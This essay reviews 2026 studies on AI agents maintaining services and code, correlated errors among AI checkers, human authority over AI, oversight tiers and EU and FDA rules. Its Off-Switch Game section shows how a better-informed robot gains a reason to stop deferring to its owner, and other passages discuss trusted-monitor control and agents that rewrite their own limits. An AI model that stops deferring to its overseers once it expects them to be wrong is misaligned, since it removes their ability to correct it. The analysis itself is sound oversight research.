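Large online services employ site reliability engineers, who find and repair faults while customers are still using the service. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on this job. Each of its 20 tasks runs a full application, such as a workplace chat system, under steady traffic with one or more faults in it. The agent has an hour and can consult logs and performance measurements. It passes only if the service runs normally for three minutes after the agent stops work and the repair survives a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault. It fails if it damages protected data or changes off-limits settings.

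OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs, averaged over its reasoning settings, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. The best single configuration passed 64.3%. The pass rate rose from 36% to 54% between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, but only from 37% to 39% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol.

Suppose a service breaks once every 30 days on average. An agent at today's level, which repairs 59% of outages, would need to call a human engineer about every 73 days, more than doubling the time between calls. An agent that repaired 95% would need to call one only every 600 days, so most of the possible gain is still to come.

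The agents were often good at finding the fault. They typically took their first correct action after 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of runs they made every change in the reference solution. But 41% of those runs failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, sometimes leaving damage such as duplicate records. In most of the others, it failed a safety check, for example by correcting a limit and then raising it too far. The agents had the measurements they needed to see whether the service had recovered, so they failed because of poor judgement, not because a person withheld information.

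More reasoning didn't help much. Across eight models, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the average cost of a run more than doubled.

The benchmark is small, and 13 of its 20 tasks use the same chat system. Fu and colleagues, some of whom work for AI companies, designed the tasks to expose weaknesses in leading models, so agents might do better on ordinary outages. They cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

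### When faults overlap

Engineers on duty have to deal with overlapping faults that nobody has clearly described. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a continuous stream of unannounced faults. The test introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with roughly six active at once, and removed each after four to twelve minutes if the agent hadn't repaired it. The agent started up every two minutes to read the alerts and act.

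The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping related alerts and finding causes. No agent repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. A set of fixed rules with no language model scored 33.5, higher than 17 of the 18 combinations of agent and model. Six of the combinations left users with worse service, on average, than doing nothing would have.

These results are weaker evidence about the best agents than they seem. Tian and colleagues used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and deliberately chose a heavy load. They didn't test a human team, which might also have struggled. One of the agents dealt with 16.7% of the faults from start to finish in a shorter run with five faults, 6.7% when there were ten, and none in the full test. Tian and colleagues also cite SREGym, a benchmark with one fault at a time, on which leading agents repaired up to 78.5% of faults.

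So an agent that copes with isolated faults may still fail when many things break at once, as Waymo's support staff did during the power cut. But Tian and colleagues calculate every score automatically from recorded evidence, and they suggest using the same scores to train agents, which could help to remove this weakness.

### Looking after a codebase

Each change to a program builds on the last, so an agent that leaves small errors makes its own later work harder. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents develop seven real software projects through 98 pieces of work. Leading models that scored over 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38% when they had to build on their own earlier work. They kept adding features at a steady rate but also broke existing ones, and errors accumulated faster than the agents could fix them. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) found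 that GPT-5.2 scored 72.8% on a standard test of isolated fixes but 22.9% on changes the size of a whole software release.

Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies. The longer tasks may simply have been harder, so the falls don't show how much damage the agents' own earlier code did.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, isolated that effect. They took sequences of three changes from 50 real projects and had agents make each later change twice with the same task and tests, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the agent's own.

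| What the researchers compared | Agent's own code, relative to the developers' code |
|---|---|
| New task solved | 5.6 percentage points worse |
| New task solved and all earlier tests still passed | 14.0 points worse |
| New task solved, when the starting code passed all earlier tests and hadn't already solved it | 2.7 points better, possibly by chance |

When an agent's code passed its tests, it was as good a starting point for further changes as the developers' code. But two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9% of the changes built on those passed every test.

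In a simple model where each change has a 46% chance of leaving everything working and nobody fixes what breaks, about two-thirds of the second and third changes would start from a faulty project, as in the study. After five changes, only 2% of projects would still be free of failures.

Running the tests after each change would catch these errors without a person present. The agents in the study couldn't run them because Pan, Zhang and colleagues kept the tests hidden. However, nearly two-thirds of the tests came from the projects' own developers, who had worked out what the software was supposed to do. The study also covered only short sequences of small changes, typically 17 lines each in the developers' versions. An agent left alone with a large project for a year might therefore create problems that it couldn't detect.

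### Who maintains the maintainer?

Even if agents become very good at all this work, a defender of premise 4 can reply that the agent doing the maintenance will also make mistakes and go out of date. Another system could maintain it, but that system would need maintenance too, and so on. Kriuk describes a version of this regress objection in machine learning, where engineers use programs to choose a model's settings and then have to choose the settings of those programs.

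A regress like this is harmless if each layer needs much less attention than the one below. For example, a model might have 50 settings, the program that tunes it five, and the program that tunes that program only one. The upper layers can also be simpler. Many machines contain a timer that restarts them if they stop responding, and although the timer can fail, it is far easier to test than the software it monitors. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which a weaker but trusted model, with a limited number of human audits, made it safer to use a stronger, untrusted model.

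The chain can also end in something other than a person. Melting ice is at 0°C at normal pressure, so a machine could check its thermometer against a bath of ice and water, without a second thermometer or a person's judgment. In software, a proof checker or a program that detects illegal memory access can provide a similar check. Ghanem notes that such tools don't share a language model's blind spots, but each covers only certain kinds of fault. A memory checker, for example, won't detect that a payroll program pays everyone twice.

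Human institutions also face the problem that every checker needs a checker. Accountants audit companies, regulators inspect the accountants, and legislators question the regulators, and all of them make mistakes and forget what they once knew. If an endless chain of checks made lasting reliability impossible, no institution could have it either. Institutions survive because their checks partly make up for one another's mistakes, and because outside events such as bankruptcies and bridge collapses expose errors that everyone missed.

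So the regress leaves open whether people must do the maintenance, but it does mean that adding more AI systems helps only if they make different mistakes.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. But if half of the errors each checker misses are ones the other always misses too, at least 5% get past both.

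More generally, let $s$ be the share of errors that every checker misses, and $r$ the chance that a checker misses any other error. If the checkers are independent on those other errors, the share that gets past $k$ checkers is

$$m_k = s + (1-s)\,r^k.$$

With $s$ at 5%, and $r$ set so that each checker still misses 10% overall, the results are:

| Number of checkers | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed if half the misses are shared |
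|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | Almost none | 5% |

The machine that fails on average once in 1,000 hours can run unattended for 105 hours at a 10% risk of failure. Two independent checkers that immediately correct what they catch extend this to about 10,500 hours at the same risk. With the shared misses included, two checkers allow only about 2,000 hours, and a third adds just 100 more.

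AI checkers do share many of their misses. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models used as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. They calculate that the ten were worth only about 3.5 independent judges, which agrees with the usual formula for correlated measurements:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5.$$

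At that correlation, any number of judges would be worth less than five independent ones. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, about 2.9% of errors would get past both, compared with 1% if the checkers were independent.

Using models from different companies helps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models' errors are more correlated when the models share a developer or underlying design, but also when both are accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge. It did not determine the cause, but one possibility is that the human raters who supplied the right answers disagreed on some cases.

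Coding agents show the same pattern. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program. The versions often failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study he cites, by Nogueira and colleagues, a vote among five versions achieved less than half the improvement that independent versions would have given. Both studies are preprints that had not yet been peer reviewed.

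This is the best practical argument for keeping people among the checkers. Ghanem expects people and AI to share fewer blind spots than two AI systems do, because they learn from different experience and for different purposes. If so, a person can be a useful second checker despite being worse than the AI. Someone who misses 30% of errors, independently of the first AI checker, would bring the joint miss rate down to 3%, while the second AI checker in the example above, with a 10% miss rate, brought it down only to 5.3%.

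But the argument supports having a different kind of checker, which doesn't have to be human. A camera in the warehouse might be more independent of the ordering agent than an employee who has just read the agent's report. Whichever checker the owner chooses, Pan, Hong and Xie warn against multiplying miss rates without evidence that the parts fail independently. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers, and Ghanem adds that the owner has to repeat the measurement whenever a model changes. The owner therefore still needs some information from outside the group of AI systems, as premise 3 requires.

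### Knowing more and having the authority

People often defend premise 4 with two claims that sound alike. One is that AI systems need people because people know things the systems don't. The other is that they need people because only people have the authority to decide what the systems are for.

Progress can make the claim about knowledge false. An engineer who understands an old database better than any AI system is indispensable only until an AI system understands it equally well or someone replaces the database.

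Greater ability doesn't give an AI system more authority, however. A scheduling system might correctly calculate that a hospital could shorten its waiting lists by ending home visits. It may predict the effects far better than the hospital's board can, but that doesn't entitle it to decide that shorter waits matter more than the patients who can't leave home.

Li and colleagues base their argument on this difference. They use the word "principal" for the person or institution with the right to set or change an AI system's goal. An AI system can help clarify what the principal already wants, because that only requires information. But setting a new goal requires authority, which comes from an institution's rules and not from being good at the work. They also discuss a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The tribunal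 rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

To work out where people are needed, Li and colleagues grade tasks on how easily somebody can verify the output, how far errors can spread or become irreversible, how much people disagree about the goal, and how much formal accountability the decision carries. This gives five tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What people do |
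|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Checking proofs, compiling programs, reconciling settlements | Write the specification and review the checking program beforehand |
| 2. Statistically auditable | Recommendations, sorting content for review | Design regular audits of samples |
| 3. Long and open-ended | Long-running agents, self-driving vehicles | Handle exceptions, with checks at intervals and before irreversible actions |
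| 4. Goal-generating | Research agendas, policy goals, defining a product | Set and revise the goals, with AI as an adviser |
| 5. Requiring an accountable person | Medical sign-off, court judgments, releasing safety-critical designs | Sign off where the rules require it |

Different parts of one job can belong to different tiers. For a coding agent, checking whether the program compiles is tier 1, and testing a sample of its wider behaviour is tier 2. A long series of edits is tier 3. If the customer hasn't decided what the program should do, that part is tier 4. Approving the release is tier 5 if the law requires an engineer to do it.

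The tiers are useful because they distinguish between tasks that need more human involvement and tasks that need less. A tier 1 agent can run with almost no outside checks, while in tier 4 the human decision is the point of the task. But the grades are only high, medium or low, and Li and colleagues admit that they are qualitative judgements. Two companies could therefore put the same agent in different tiers, and a company that wanted fewer checks would have a reason to choose the lower one.

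Liu and Xu instead divide decisions by risk. They would let AI make low-risk decisions alone, require supervision for moderate-risk ones, and limit AI to a supporting role in high-risk ones, such as controlling a surgical robot. The two schemes can conflict. A calculation that moves billions of pounds between banks is high-risk, but tier 1 would allow it to run with almost no human attention if a program can check every figure. Li and colleagues have the better rule for such a task, because a person rechecking the sums would help little and would introduce new mistakes.

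### How often authority needs exercising

The authority argument is strong, but it supports much less than premise 4. It doesn't cover AI systems that no longer serve people, and it doesn't determine how often people have to check on the others. A board that spends one day a year reviewing an agent's goals keeps its authority, even if the agent runs unattended for the other 364 days. The right interval depends partly on how quickly people's purposes change. "Keep the flat at 20 degrees" may be a good instruction for years, then become a bad one when a baby comes home. A person has to set the new temperature, or at least have said in advance that the system may adjust it for a baby.

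Such advance permission can be broad. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person define an "action envelope", a set of actions that an AI system may take without asking, all reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. For example, the system might disconnect a computer that seemed to be leaking data, and somebody would review the decision afterwards. He argues that people have to keep three functions: deciding what the system should do, answering for it, and being able to stop it. None of these requires a person to approve individual actions.

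Legislators could also assign authority differently. Ghanem accepts that a jurisdiction might one day stop requiring a person to be accountable for an AI system, in which case he would have to argue the point again. Li and colleagues would reply that the authority still came from people, because people made that law. This is correct, but such a remote human role doesn't help an owner work out whether anyone has to be present.

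A harder problem is that a person can have authority over a system without understanding it well enough to use that authority. Li and colleagues require whoever signs off to have enough evidence, time and power to act. Otherwise that person may only take the blame. As AI systems gain more knowledge, the people in charge may find it harder to tell whether a proposal serves their purposes, so the claims about knowledge and authority are less separate in practice than in theory.

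A simple version of the Off-Switch Game, which Li and colleagues mention, shows how this affects an AI system's reasons to defer to people. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of helping its owner by 10 points and a 40% chance of harming the owner by 10. If the robot acts, the owner gains 2 points on average. If it lets the owner decide first, and the owner always judges correctly, the average gain is 6 points. If the owner is right only 60% of the time, the average gain falls back to 2, so deferring no longer helps.

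If the robot gets better information and has a 95% chance of being right, acting alone is worth 9 points on average, while deferring to an owner who is right 90% of the time is worth only 8.5. A robot that deferred only because of the owner's knowledge would then have a reason to stop deferring. If people want it to continue, they will have to build it to respect their authority even when it expects them to be wrong.

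### Whether such systems should exist

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face make a different argument in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They rank agents by how much control users give up, and conclude that the risks to people grow with each step. Agents at the top of the scale can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set. They argue that developers should not build these agents, and should keep human control over the ones they do build.

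This is an argument about what people should do, and it doesn't support premise 4. If AI systems could never run without people, nobody would need to warn against building ones that could. Mitchell and colleagues also object to systems that can rewrite their own rules, which is a narrower category than systems that run unattended. A driverless metro can run all day with no staff aboard, but it can't rewrite its own rules, so it is far below the top of their scale.

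Ghanem agrees that people should keep control of purposes and be able to halt a system, but he thinks a general demand for human oversight is too broad. He says a practical framework must allow for results like those of the DARPA contest, where automated systems found most of the planted flaws without human help. He would allow more autonomy where an independent tool can verify the work and somebody can undo it. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that developers tend to widen a system's permissions once it has done well. Ghanem's limits protect people only if the system can't change them and its owner doesn't change them without a good reason.

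### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly regulated who must be able to oversee and answer for an AI system, and have left open who does the routine maintenance. The European Union's AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine and hiring. Once those rules apply, Article 14 will require developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Li and colleagues, the oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations and stop it. Ghanem adds that the Act names automation bias as a danger they must remain aware of.

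Article 72 will require the company that provides a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. Software can do much of that work, but the company remains responsible for it.

Neither article sets a fixed interval for checking the system. But an owner who left a high-risk system running with nobody able to step in would struggle to comply with Article 14, even if the system never made a mistake. So for these systems, the law can require people to be available even when there is no technical need.

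The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers seek approval for some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it intends to make to an AI-based device, how it will test each new version, and how the changes could affect patients. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, a company could plan to retrain a model that reads scans and commit to releasing the new version only if it passes a specified test.

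Under such a plan, people authorize the maintenance before it begins. Software could in principle do the retraining and run the test within the plan's limits. A change outside the plan, such as using the model to look for a different disease, generally has to go back to the regulator.
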